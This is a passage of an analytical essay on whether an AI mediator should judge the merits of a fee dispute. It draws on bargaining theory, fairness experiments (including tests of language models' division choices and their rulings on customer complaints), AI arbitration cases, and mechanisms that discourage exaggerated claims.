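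For a dispute that is only about money, the most defensible version of this approach is probably to measure each side's gain in dollars and split the surplus equally. The three solutions then agree, equal gains and equal sacrifices are the same, and the assistant doesn't have to guess either side's attitude to risk. The approach still has to justify using the fallbacks, and it still takes no account of the job. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) observes that most of the theory describes bargaining in terms of utilities alone. If Ana had worked 90 of the 100 hours and everything else were the same, the formula would still give her $4,500.

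## The view that the mediator should judge the merits as an outsider would

Even without a theory of bargaining, most people would think $4,500 too little for someone who had worked 90 hours of a 100-hour job. A mediator could make the same kind of judgement. It would look at what Ana and Ben had each done and what they had promised each other, as a stranger with nothing to gain would, and tell them what each deserves.

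This matters most when one party is simply right. Suppose Ana finds an email in which she and Ben agreed, before the job, to divide the fee by hours. She claims the $6,000 this gives her. Ben remembers the conversation differently and still claims $6,000. Splitting the surplus over their fallbacks would give Ana $4,500. The contested garment rule would give her $5,000, because each would concede $4,000 to the other and they would split the remaining $2,000 equally. Under both formulas, Ana loses money because of Ben's mistake, and a strict facilitator would allow this as long as she consented.

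A mediator who tries to correct each side's beliefs could also use an outside judgement of the merits to tell whether a party who lowers her claim has become more accurate or has given in.

### The impartial spectator

Adam Smith worked out the best-known version of this idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought our own interests look larger to us than other people's, much as a small window can seem to hold a whole landscape. To compare them properly, he argued, we have to view both "from the place and with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either side, whom he called the impartial spectator. He also called self-deceit "the source of half the disorders of human life", and later experiments on bargaining suggest this was only a mild exaggeration.

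Unlike a person behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, Smith's spectator knows all the facts and has no interests in the matter. The veil pointed to an equal split of Ana and Ben's fee regardless of who had worked longer, but a spectator can decide that the one who worked 60 hours deserves more than the one who worked 40.

Smith mostly wanted people to imagine the spectator for themselves, but Spamann's experiment with law students showed that a reminder to be neutral achieves little. A third party has no stake, so they don't have to imagine having none. The economist James Konow tested the difference this makes in an experiment published in 2000. Students earned money by preparing letters for mailing, and two students' earnings went into a common pot. Sometimes one of the two divided the pot, and sometimes a third student did so for a fixed payment.

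In an experiment by Konow, students with no stake divided money between workers who had prepared letters. They tended to divide it in proportion to the work when the workers had chosen how many letters to prepare, and equally when the difference in earnings came from something the workers couldn't control, such as the rate of pay the experimenter had given them. Students who divided money between themselves and someone else kept more than this pattern would have given them. Konow concluded that people without a stake hold others accountable only for what they can control. In a 2009 paper on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, he argued that the judgements of people without a stake also move closer together as they learn more of the relevant facts.

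### Outsiders disagree too

Other experiments have found that people use several rules of fairness, so an AI would have to do more than apply Konow's. In a study published in 2007, Cappelen, Hole, Sørensen and Tungodden had Norwegian students choose how much money to invest and randomly gave each a high or low rate of return. Students then divided the joint proceeds with a partner. The researchers used a statistical model to separate what each student thought fair from how selfish they were. They estimated that about 44 percent thought an equal split was fair, 38 percent thought shares should be proportional to what each person had invested, and 18 percent thought people should keep whatever their investment had produced.

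Those students had money at stake, so the result depends on the model correctly separating fairness from greed. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden avoided this problem in a 2020 study of about 2,000 Americans and Norwegians, who decided how two strangers should share their earnings. One worker had earned $6 and the other nothing, and the person deciding gained nothing either way. When the $6 went to the more productive worker, roughly a third of the Norwegians still divided it equally, compared with about 15 percent of the Americans. When luck decided who got the $6, a sizeable minority in both countries left the unlucky worker with nothing.

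So taking away the stake removes only one source of disagreement. An outsider has no reason to favour Ana, but may still believe in equal shares, paying people for their hours, or letting them keep what they bring in. An AI that reproduced the average American's judgement would sometimes decide differently from one that reproduced the average Norwegian's, even though neither would be biased towards a party.

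### What an outsider could tell Ana and Ben

In the original dispute, without the email, an outsider could divide the fee equally or by hours. It's hard to divide it by what each of them produced, because the whole fee depended on both Ben's client and the work. One way to give Ben credit for the client is to pay him a finder's fee first and divide the rest by hours.

| Standard | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
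| Hours worked | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 percent finder's fee, the rest by hours | $5,400 | $4,600 |
| Equal shares | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 percent finder's fee, the rest by hours | $4,800 | $5,200 |

An outsider who can't choose between these can still tell the parties what their claims require. For Ben to get $6,000, his finder's fee would have to be a third of the whole payment. For Ana to get $7,000 with no finder's fee, an hour of her work would have to be worth 56 percent more than an hour of his. Neither has offered any evidence for that. If they can't find any, and if finders in their trade usually get between 10 and 20 percent, the defensible range for Ana's share narrows from $4,000–$7,000 to $4,800–$6,000.

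Research can also help establish what finders usually get. The Pennsylvania unions and school boards each picked the comparable districts that suited them, and Ana and Ben would probably do the same with finder's fees. An outsider has less reason to pick selectively. The best thing about judging the merits seems to be that it can rule out claims that no reasonable standard supports, even where reasonable standards conflict.

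### Which standards language models choose

An AI that judges has to use some standard, and developers may not know which one they have built in. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

In one problem, three people have to share three objects and five units of money. The first person values the objects at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. Suppose they take one object each, in that order, and the second person gets the money. Everyone then has a share worth 45 to them, but the third person envies the first because she values the first object at 50. Giving her the money instead raises her share to 50 and ends the envy, but it leaves the second person with 40.

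| | Equal satisfaction | No envy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% |

The results were similar for the other problems. People often accepted some waste to make everyone equally satisfied. The models rarely did. They more often chose divisions that avoided waste or envy, even when this left one person much better off than another.

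The models' method may explain this more than their values do. Their explanations showed that they often handed out objects one at a time to whoever valued them highly, and made mistakes in comparing numbers. When Hosseini and Khanna gave them a short list of possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of the five problems. Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never did. A mediator built on GPT-4o might therefore draft an unequal settlement and then, if shown an equal one, call that one fairer.

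Telling a model which standard to care about didn't reliably help. When told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced a division that did so about 17 percent of the time, and the other models did worse. The order in which the prompt listed the people or objects could also change the answer, which is a concern if a model is to judge disputes.

The researchers also made the model one of the recipients. All four models' answers changed, but sometimes a model gave itself more and sometimes it sacrificed its own share to benefit the others. People's answers did not change significantly when they became recipients. Unlike the participants in the mock lawsuit, they had little to interpret in their own favour, because the problems stated everybody's valuations exactly and nothing real was at stake. The models' mixed results are a reason for a mediator not to assume that a model told to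 speak for Ana and a model told to judge her case will share a view of fairness.

Models have improved a lot since 2024 and should no longer have difficulty finding the equal division in a three-person problem, though they may still not prefer it. The problems also leave out what Ana and Ben are arguing about, because nobody had worked for the objects. If the mediator considers only the sum of money and ignores the hours and introductions behind it, then equal satisfaction, absence of envy and concern for the worse-off person all point to $5,000 each.

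### Ninety-nine complaints and three AI judges

*The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, describes a test of newer models on 99 real complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The complaints were about problems such as unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some complaints to Kleros, an online platform where randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. Each model received the rules the human jurors had used and had to find for the customer or the company.

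| Model | For the customer | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The human jurors' results were closer to Opus 4.7's. Ast and his colleagues conclude that different models can have opposite leanings. This overstates the difference, since all three found for the company in the great majority of cases. But a customer with a good claim would care a great deal whether the judge upholds 3 of 99 complaints or 14.

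The change between the two versions of Claude is more striking. They gave the same answer in 88 of the 99 cases, but ten of the 11 changes went from the customer to the company. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split that lopsided would come up about once in 85 tries. The agreement on 88 cases is also not much more than chance would produce. Two judges who found for the company as often as these versions did, but picked the winning customers at random, would agree in about 81. Both versions upheld the customer's complaint in only four cases.

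One of the changed cases concerned a payment of about $60 on a card the customer had not used since 2022. Lemon had no evidence the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 took this as a strong sign of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not. It applied this stricter view of the burden of proof across the changed cases, including the one that went to the customer. It also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour.

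The two versions differed on who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, as people do, and neither was careless. The answer could easily decide Ana and Ben's dispute. If Ben has to prove what his introduction was worth and can't, Ana gets $6,000. If Ana has to prove that partners on a joint job should share by hours and can't, a judge might fall back on equal shares and give her $5,000.

The experiment doesn't show which model judged best, because nobody knows the right answers. It also reports no repeat runs of the same version, so some of the 11 changes might have happened without an update. The three authors also have an interest in the subject. Ast founded Kleros and is its chief executive, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend panels of judges over single judges, and Kleros's business is running panels. But these limitations don't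 explain why ten of the 11 changes went in the same direction.

### AI in arbitration

Arbitration services have gone further than mediators in letting AI judge disputes, though they keep a person in charge. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards (arbitrators' decisions). The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and has since opened it to commercial cases.

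The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the procedure. Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator. They submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft.

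Few people seem to have tried the tool at first. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The American Arbitration Association advertises decisions 20 to 25 percent faster and savings of at least 35 percent. It gave the same figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, attributing them to early testing.

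That document also says the tool does not yet suit complex or subjective cases. Ana and Ben's dispute is small and has only two sides, but it is subjective in the relevant way. A construction arbitrator can usually start from a contract and apply the law. Before the launch, the American Arbitration Association compared the AI's results with completed cases, and its *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) gives the standard as parity with human arbitrators, not perfection. This is sensible where there are 1,500 awards to learn from. No such collection exists for friends who split a fee without writing anything down, and if one did, its awards would reflect the standards of whoever decided them.

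Human review protects the parties only if the reviewer reconsiders the case. The law firm Travers Smith points to the risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. Since the parties can't compare the draft with the award, they can't tell whether the arbitrator judged the dispute or just approved the draft. It would help if the association published how often its arbitrators change the draft's result.

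A Canadian case shows what can happen without such a system. The Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award* (2026) records that an association of residential care providers and one of the providers asked the court to annul an award that a sole arbitrator had made in August 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. The court annulled the award in April 2026 and held that arbitrators may use AI only to assist with a decision, not to drive it.

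Invented citations are easy to check, but Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors. If an arbitrator signs a competent AI draft without thinking about it, a court would have no evidence of that.

American courts might not intervene even when the errors are obvious. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes the law professor David Horton, who doubts that an invented citation alone would get an award overturned, because federal law allows challenges on only a few grounds and courts generally can't review an arbitrator's reasoning. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, questions whether an award would be enforceable if no human had approved it. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from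 delegating decisions to generative AI.

### Who chose the judge?

These legal disputes come from a more general objection, that even a wise judgement can't bind anyone without authority. An arbitrator gets her authority from the parties, who agreed to arbitrate and often helped to choose her. An assistant that Ana opened on her phone has no such authority over Ben. He didn't choose it, he doesn't know why it measures contributions in hours, and he can't ask it to step down. If he agreed only to mediation, he also didn't agree to a verdict.

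A company that knew how the three models had ruled on the Lemon complaints would have a good reason to name ChatGPT 5.5 in its customer contracts. Ast and his colleagues point out that even naming a particular model may not protect anyone for long, because developers release new versions on a schedule the parties don't control. A customer could sign up when the model upholds 14 of 99 complaints and find, by the time they complain, that a new version upholds five.

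Whether people accept AI decisions is a separate question from whether those decisions have authority, but a mediator needs both parties to accept the result. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, reviews the research on legal decisions. Many studies find that people see human decisions as fairer, but the preference depends on the kind of case, the stage of the process and how much control the AI has. People tend to credit AI with consistency, accuracy and impartiality, and human judges with empathy and a willingness to listen. Much of this research predates current language models.

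In one set of experiments, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, people thought a procedure less fair when an algorithm replaced a human judge. The review reports that doubts about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of that drop, and doubts about having a chance to speak for only 2 percent. The drop was also smaller when the AI judge held a hearing or gave reasons people could follow. Perhaps a hearing helps mainly because it makes people think the judge has considered their case properly. If so, people may become more willing to accept AI decisions as they come to believe AI is accurate.

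Familiarity may help too, though the evidence is thin. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who don't. But professionals who already trust it are more likely to use it, and they aren't the parties to the dispute. It is harder to get the party who does worse to accept the result. If Ana sincerely believes she deserves $7,000, she will see an opinion that she should get $5,400 as the AI's mistake, just as litigants can blame a judge.

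### Panels, disclosure and opinions that don't bind

Ast and his colleagues would treat AI judges much as arbitration has treated human ones. Institutions would keep lists of approved models. Each case record would name the model and version, and a party could object to a model with a known leaning. Because models cost little to run, dozens could hear the same case and vote.

Disclosure would be more useful with an AI than it is with a person. Anyone can see how a model leans by asking it to decide 99 old cases first, which nobody can ask of a prospective arbitrator. The three authors found the change between versions this way. If a mediator published results like these for every version it used, Ben could at least see whether it usually favours hours over introductions before he agreed to use it.

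Panels are less of a remedy than they appear. Voting cancels out leanings that differ between judges, but it can strengthen one that they share. If the three models in the experiment had decided each complaint by majority, the customer would have won between four and seven cases, going by the published numbers. Opus 4.7 on its own upheld 14, and its results were closest to those of the human jurors. Two of the three models are versions of the same model, so a more varied panel might do better. Still, adding more models that put the burden of proof on the customer would only make the result more certain. A panel also can't settle a disagreement of principle. If a third of its members favour equal shares and are outvoted, Ben may reasonably want to know.

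The assistant could also give an opinion and leave the decision to Ana and Ben. This removes most of the objection about authority, because the opinion wouldn't bind them. The American Arbitration Association already offers something similar in its Resolution Simulator, which, according to Quinn Emanuel, produces a non-binding, simulated outcome from one party's submission. Relying on one submission is a drawback when people's sense of fairness favours themselves. Ana would describe her 60 hours in detail and mention the client in passing, and a favourable result would then seem to her like independent confirmation. An opinion for two parties should draw on both accounts, and both parties should see it.

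The form of the judgment also matters. Negotiators can get stuck on a single figure, as happened to the mediator whose talks stalled at an AI's suggestion. The assistant could instead tell Ana and Ben that nothing they have produced supports $7,000 for her or $6,000 for him. It could add that Ana should get $6,000 if introductions earn nothing in their trade, and between $4,800 and $5,400 if they earn 10 to 20 percent. Ana and Ben could then each dispute a particular step, and if the assistant preferred one standard, it could say so and explain why.

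An opinion of this kind is only as reliable as the facts behind it. Ana's hours may be on a timesheet, but only Ben knows whether he found the client with one phone call or after three weeks of lunches, and he knows how much he stands to gain from his answer.

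## Whether exaggeration pays, and which procedures discourage it

Ben might describe three weeks of lunches because he remembers three weeks, or because he has noticed that a longer story could get him more. Ana's $7,000 could likewise be a bluff, a sincere bias or a principle. The mediator can't tell which in either case, so it will treat a dishonest claim the same as a sincere one. If its method gives people more for claiming more, it rewards lying and tempts honest people to lie too.

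An AI assistant has more reason than a human mediator to worry about exaggeration. It may handle thousands of disputes in much the same way, and anyone can test different claims on a private copy before the real conversation starts.

### What another $1,000 of claim is worth

Suppose Ana raises her claim from $7,000 to $8,000, while Ben stays at $6,000 and so still offers her $4,000.

| Method | Ana gets if she claims $7,000 | Ana gets if she claims $8,000 |
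|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference | $5,500 | $6,000 |
| Contested garment | $5,500 | $6,000 |
| Proportional to claims | $5,385 | $5,714 |
| Equal awards up to the claim | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Nash, with money as utility | $4,500 | $4,500 |

Under the first two methods, she gains 50 cents for each extra dollar she claims. Ben can raise his claim too. If he goes up to $7,000, the contested garment rule returns them to $5,500 and $4,500, but their claims are now further apart and they are probably angrier. Neither has a reason to stop until both claim the whole fee. Each then gets $5,000, and the claims no longer reflect hours or clients.

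The Nash solution ignores claims, so Ana gains nothing by raising hers. But she can gain by misreporting her fallback or how much she values public credit, because the formula uses both. If she says another customer would pay her $3,000, when her real fallback is $1,000, her share rises by $1,000. If she says public credit is worth only $300 to her, when it is really worth $1,700, the formula deducts $250 from her fee for the credit instead of $950.

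Both lies are risky. If Ana said that credit was worth $100 to her, less than the $200 it costs Ben, the program would leave it out and she would be $750 worse off than if she had told the truth. If she and Ben each claimed a fallback of $5,500, the program would find no deal acceptable to both, and they would lose $7,000.

### A limit on every mediator

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can remove the temptation to lie without losing some deals.

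Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object that they can't divide. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent and could lie anywhere in their ranges. Because the ranges overlap, neither person can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. Both care only about their average gain, not risk. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless it forces someone to take part at an expected loss or an outsider puts in money.

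This result covers procedures with any number of rounds, private sessions and opportunities to lie. The proof uses the revelation principle. For any procedure, a mediator could instead ask both people for the truth, work out which lies they would have found it best to tell under that procedure, and give them the outcome those lies would have produced. Neither person would then gain by lying to the mediator. So if no procedure that makes honesty worthwhile can secure every good deal, no other procedure can either.

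The dispute over the fee fits Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem if each party's fallback, meaning what they would get without a deal, is known only to them. Ana is in effect selling Ben her agreement. Agreeing costs her her fallback, and her agreement is worth $10,000 minus his own fallback to Ben. Suppose each fallback is equally likely to be any amount up to $10,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the best possible procedure then reaches a deal only when it would leave the parties at least $2,500 better off in total. The procedure misses about 44 percent of the deals worth making, but because those are the ones with the smallest gains, it still secures 84 percent of the possible gains. To secure the rest, somebody would have to contribute at least $1,667 to each dispute.

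A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson does as well as any procedure can in this case. Ana and Ben each name the smallest share they will accept. If the two amounts total $10,000 or less, they split what is left over, and otherwise the talks fail. The best strategy for each, if the other follows it too, is to ask for $2,500 plus two thirds of their fallback. If both used this strategy and Ana's fallback were $4,000 and Ben's $4,500, she would ask for $5,167 and he would ask for $5,500. Together they would ask for $667 too much and lose a deal worth $1,500 more than their combined fallbacks.

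A mediator can sometimes avoid the theorem's result, because it depends on conditions that may not hold. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, restates the theorem as applying when the gains from trade are uncertain. Ana and Ben's gains are certain because everyone knows that their fallbacks are $1,000 and $2,000, so a mediator could propose $5,000 each and both would do better by accepting. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption that a dollar is always worth the same to a person, and constructs an efficient procedure that sometimes uses a lottery to decide who gets the object. Asking to see Ben's other offer in writing makes his fallback less private, and arbitration removes the right to walk out.

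The theorem also assumes that people know their own values. If Ana sincerely thinks she could get $4,000 elsewhere, when she would really get $1,000, she will add her strategic margin to a figure that is already too high. She would then lose more deals than she would through strategy alone.

### Divide-and-choose

People can't exaggerate their claims if the procedure doesn't ask for any. The oldest such procedure is to have one person divide and the other choose. If Ana divides the $10,000, she will make two piles of $5,000, because Ben would take any larger one.

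With several things to divide, the result depends on whether the divider knows the chooser's preferences. Suppose one pile contains the public credit and the other contains the first chance at the client's next job. Each is worth $1,700 to the person who wants it and $200 to the other. If Ana doesn't know which Ben wants, she can protect herself by making the piles equally valuable to her. She puts $4,250 with the credit and $5,750 with the next job, and Ben takes the second pile. If she knows he wants the next job, she can put nearly $5,750 with the credit and Ben will still take the other pile. Knowing his preferences is worth almost $1,500 to her, so Ben has a reason to hide them. A mediator who has heard both sides in private should therefore be careful about helping the divider.

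Sincere bias can stop the parties from using the procedure at all, even though it can't change how much money goes into the piles. Ana believes she is owed $7,000 for work she has already done. To her, dividing the fee as if they had found it in the street would mean that her work doesn't count.

### Adjusted winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed the adjusted winner procedure for two people with several things to divide. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps. Each person spreads the same number of points over the items, and each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. The person who is ahead then transfers items to the other, starting with the one for which the ratio of their points is closest to one, until each has the same total by their own points. At most one item has to be split.

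Suppose Ana gives 84 of her 100 points to the fee, 14 to the credit and 2 to the next job. Ben also gives 84 to the fee, but 2 to the credit and 14 to the next job. Ana gets the credit and Ben gets the next job. They tie on the fee and split it equally, so each ends up with 56 points. If both are honest, neither prefers the other's share, and no other division would be better for both.

Ana can do better if she knows Ben's points. She needs to beat only his 2 points to win the credit, so she gives it 3 and moves the other 11 to the fee. The procedure then counts the credit as only 3 points for her and compensates her with money, so she gets the credit and $5,307. But if she gives the credit only 1 point, Ben wins it. She then gets $5,525 and no credit, which leaves her more than $1,100 worse off than if she had been honest.

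Aziz and colleagues show that an honest person gets at least half of the total value by her own count, whatever the other person reports. They also show that there is always a near-stable outcome in which one person is honest and the other submits almost a copy of the honest person's points. If Ben did this, Ana would get the credit and about $4,286, together worth 50 points to her, and Ben would get everything else. With a tie-breaking rule that takes the parties' true preferences into account, fully stable outcomes also exist, and they preserve at least three quarters of the best possible total satisfaction, so lying mostly moves value from one party to the other.

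Adjusted winner deals well with one kind of sincere bias. Someone who feels that everything matters enormously still has only 100 points to divide, so a general sense of grievance doesn't affect the result. But the procedure takes no account of who worked the 60 hours, so it excludes the part of Ana's claim that was right along with any exaggeration.

### Final-offer arbitration

An arbitrator who splits the difference encourages extreme offers. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must pick one without changing it, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

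Suppose Ana and Ben both expect the arbitrator's own figure for Ana's share to lie between $4,800 and $6,000, with every amount equally likely, and the arbitrator will pick the offer closer to that figure. Ana's best offer is then $6,000 and Ben's is $4,800. Each offer has an even chance of being picked, so Ana gets $5,400 on average. If she asked for $7,000 instead, she would win only if the arbitrator's figure was above $5,900, which is one chance in 12. Exaggerating by $1,000 would therefore lower her average by $417, to $4,983.

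The loss is the same if she is sincere. Suppose Ana has read the file with a side to defend, and expects the arbitrator's figure to be between $5,800 and $7,000. An offer of $7,000 looks best to her, and she thinks it has a 92 percent chance of winning when it really has 8 percent. She would also turn down any settlement below about $6,800. Someone who is bluffing can lower her demand before submitting a final offer, but Ana doesn't know that her estimate is biased.

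Real negotiators seem to make this mistake in a milder form. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987) cites an experiment in which people estimated, on average, a 68 percent chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer. The true average must be 50 percent, because the arbitrator chooses one of the two offers.

Even so, more negotiations end in agreement under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. Bazerman and Farber used this difference to test whether excessive optimism explains why talks fail. As in the standard model of lawsuits, the costs of disagreeing leave room for a deal, and optimism on both sides shrinks it. If optimism were the main problem and equally strong under both systems, final-offer arbitration should leave more room for a deal when both sides expect the same award. They calculated that it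 leaves less. So optimism alone can't explain the failures, unless it is weaker under final-offer arbitration because people have to write an offer that might win.

The usual argument for final-offer arbitration also overstates how much conventional arbitration rewards extreme offers. Bazerman and Farber point out that if arbitrators split the difference, the parties would make infinitely extreme offers, which they don't. Arbitrators seem to form their own view of the facts and give less weight to offers that look unreasonable. An AI that judges the merits could also discount such offers, and unlike a final-offer arbitrator, it wouldn't have to choose between two bad ones.

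*Bargaining and Arbitration with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (2007) finds that, in theory, final-offer arbitration can also systematically favour the side with better information about what there is to divide. Ben alone knows what went into finding the client, so he might be better able to judge how much he can claim before the mediator would choose the other side's offer.

### Eighteen years of police pay

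New Jersey used final-offer arbitration for police and firefighters' pay from 1978. Ashenfelter and Dahl's *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* examines 896 cases from the first 18 years to see what happened when a side hired an expert, usually a lawyer, to help with its case.

| Who hired an expert | Cases the employer won |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% |
| Union only | 19% |
| Employer only | 71% |
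| Both sides | 45% |

Hiring an expert helped a side a great deal if the other side had none, but made no clear difference if both had one. Each side therefore had good reason to pay for an expert, although both would have saved money if neither had hired one. A case in the 1980s cost the union around $5,000 in legal fees and the employer up to $15,000. Both sides hired experts in 31 percent of cases in 1978 and in 82 percent by 1995.

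The final offers were usually close, with a median gap of 1.7 percentage points of pay, even though the parties had failed to settle these disputes themselves. This fits the idea that the procedure discourages extreme offers, but the data include no conventional arbitration for comparison. Ashenfelter and Dahl also acknowledge that sides with stronger cases may have been more willing to hire experts, so the table may overstate how much the experts helped.

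From 1978 to 1981, the gap between the offers was more than 40 percent larger when the employer had no expert, and afterwards this difference almost disappeared. The version of the paper published in 2012 attributes this pattern to employers' learning rather than to experts correcting their clients' bias, although the 2005 working paper had "self-serving biases" in its title. On this account, employers at first didn't realise how much a union's expert could sway the arbitrator, so their offers were too low, and in time they found out. An employer that had lost to a union with an expert was about 26 percentage points more likely to hire an expert next time than an employer that had won.

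If that is right, people can learn to make better offers by losing repeatedly, but Ana and Ben won't have that chance. Each could cheaply ask an AI to help with their offers. The New Jersey results suggest that this would neither help nor hurt them much if both did it, but that a mediator should worry if only one did.

### Betting on the disputed fact

Some disagreements about fairness are partly disagreements about the future. Suppose Ben thinks his introduction is worth $2,000 because the client will offer them another job within a year, and Ana thinks the client won't. They could divide the fee by hours now and agree that Ana will pay Ben $2,000 if the offer comes.

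If Ben puts the chance at 90 percent, he expects $5,800 in all, close to the $6,000 he claimed. If Ana puts it at 10 percent, she expects to keep $5,800. Together they expect $11,600 from a $10,000 fee. Such a gap in expectations usually makes a deal harder to reach, but with a contingent payment it makes a deal more attractive to both.

It also discourages exaggeration. If Ben has been talking up the client but privately thinks the chance is 30 percent, the package is worth only $4,600 to him, so he has to accept a bad bet or explain why he doesn't want it. The mediator can't be certain what a refusal means, since Ben might just dislike risk, but it learns more than it would by asking him how sure he is.

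When the bias is sincere, the payment wins agreement almost too easily. The more self-serving the forecasts are, the better the deal looks to both sides, and one of them will be disappointed. A mediator that thinks the client is very unlikely to return would be offering Ben a bet it expects him to lose. It should probably tell him so, even at the risk of losing the deal.

The event must be one that both people can check and neither can control. Ana also talks to the client, and the $2,000 gives her a reason to discourage the client by seeming busy next spring. The method also helps only with predictions. If Ana accepts that the client will return but still thinks that introductions earn nothing, no future event will show who is right. Listing weaknesses had the same limitation.

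### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Another approach accepts that people have different ideas of fairness, but tries to ensure that nobody profits by adopting one that favours them. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts with two players who get 12 points each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they don't. One offers a deal that gives him 14 points and the other player 9. She would gain a point by accepting, but Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because otherwise everyone who knows how she decides will offer her 9.

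Suppose the other side honestly thinks the fair result is 11 for her and 13 for himself. If she gives in, she rewards people for having skewed ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests she could instead accept a deal that gives her 10 and him 11. He gets less than the 12 he would have got under her idea of fairness, so he gains nothing by insisting on his own. Both still get more than 8.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Shlomi explains a popular version of the rule, in which you accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side would have done better, on average, by making a fair one. If a fair deal would gain each side $10, and someone offers you $4 and keeps $15, you accept a little less than two thirds of the time, so their average gain is just under $10.

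Ben thinks a fair split would give Ana $4,000, which is $3,000 more than her fallback. Her demand for $7,000 would gain her $6,000. If he accepts with a probability just under 1/2, she gains slightly less than $3,000 on average, so the higher demand doesn't pay. Ana thinks a fair split would give Ben $3,000, only $1,000 above his fallback. His demand for $6,000 would gain him $4,000, so she accepts with a probability just under 1/4.

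This should work on someone who is bluffing. If Ana knows that Ben will follow the rule, and she isn't really attached to $7,000, she can ask for $4,000 and be sure of getting it. But if she sincerely thinks $7,000 is fair, she will see asking for $4,000 as giving in to his bias, which she shouldn't do under her own version of the rule. Even though neither of them is lying, the talks fail more than half the time if she makes her demand and more than three quarters of the time if Ben makes his. On average, Ana and Ben lose at least $3,500 in the first case and $5,250 in the second.

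The rule leads to far fewer refusals when people nearly agree. If Ana asked for $4,500, Ben would accept almost six times out of seven. The rule is therefore reasonable for small differences of opinion, but it leads to a great many refusals over the large ones that send people to a mediator.

It doesn't remove every reason to lie either. Shlomi notes that bargaining methods that aim for efficient deals are vulnerable to lies about what people want. Under this rule, Ana would benefit from understating her fallback. If Ben believed she would get nothing without a deal, he would think she stood to gain $4,000 from a fair split and $7,000 from her demand, so he would accept four times out of seven. Her real average gain would be about $3,430, more than the $3,000 she would get by asking for what he thinks fair. Under the Nash solution, she would instead benefit from overstating her fallback.

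### Leaving part of the money on the table

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule without a lottery, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Ana would get the $4,000 that Ben allows her, Ben would get the $3,000 that Ana allows him, and neither would get the remaining $3,000. If Ana raised her claim to $7,500, she would still get $4,000, but Ben would get $500 less.

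This is the contested garment rule without its last step, the equal split of the contested $3,000. That split rewards exaggeration, but it also keeps the money from going to waste. If Ana and Ben expect the mediator to relent and share out the leftover money, they again have a reason to exaggerate.

Another commenter objected that under Armstrong's rule, Ana can cut Ben's share without losing anything herself, so she could do it out of spite, or threaten to. Yudkowsky's approach avoids this by reducing a person's own payoff for each extra bit of unfairness they ask for.

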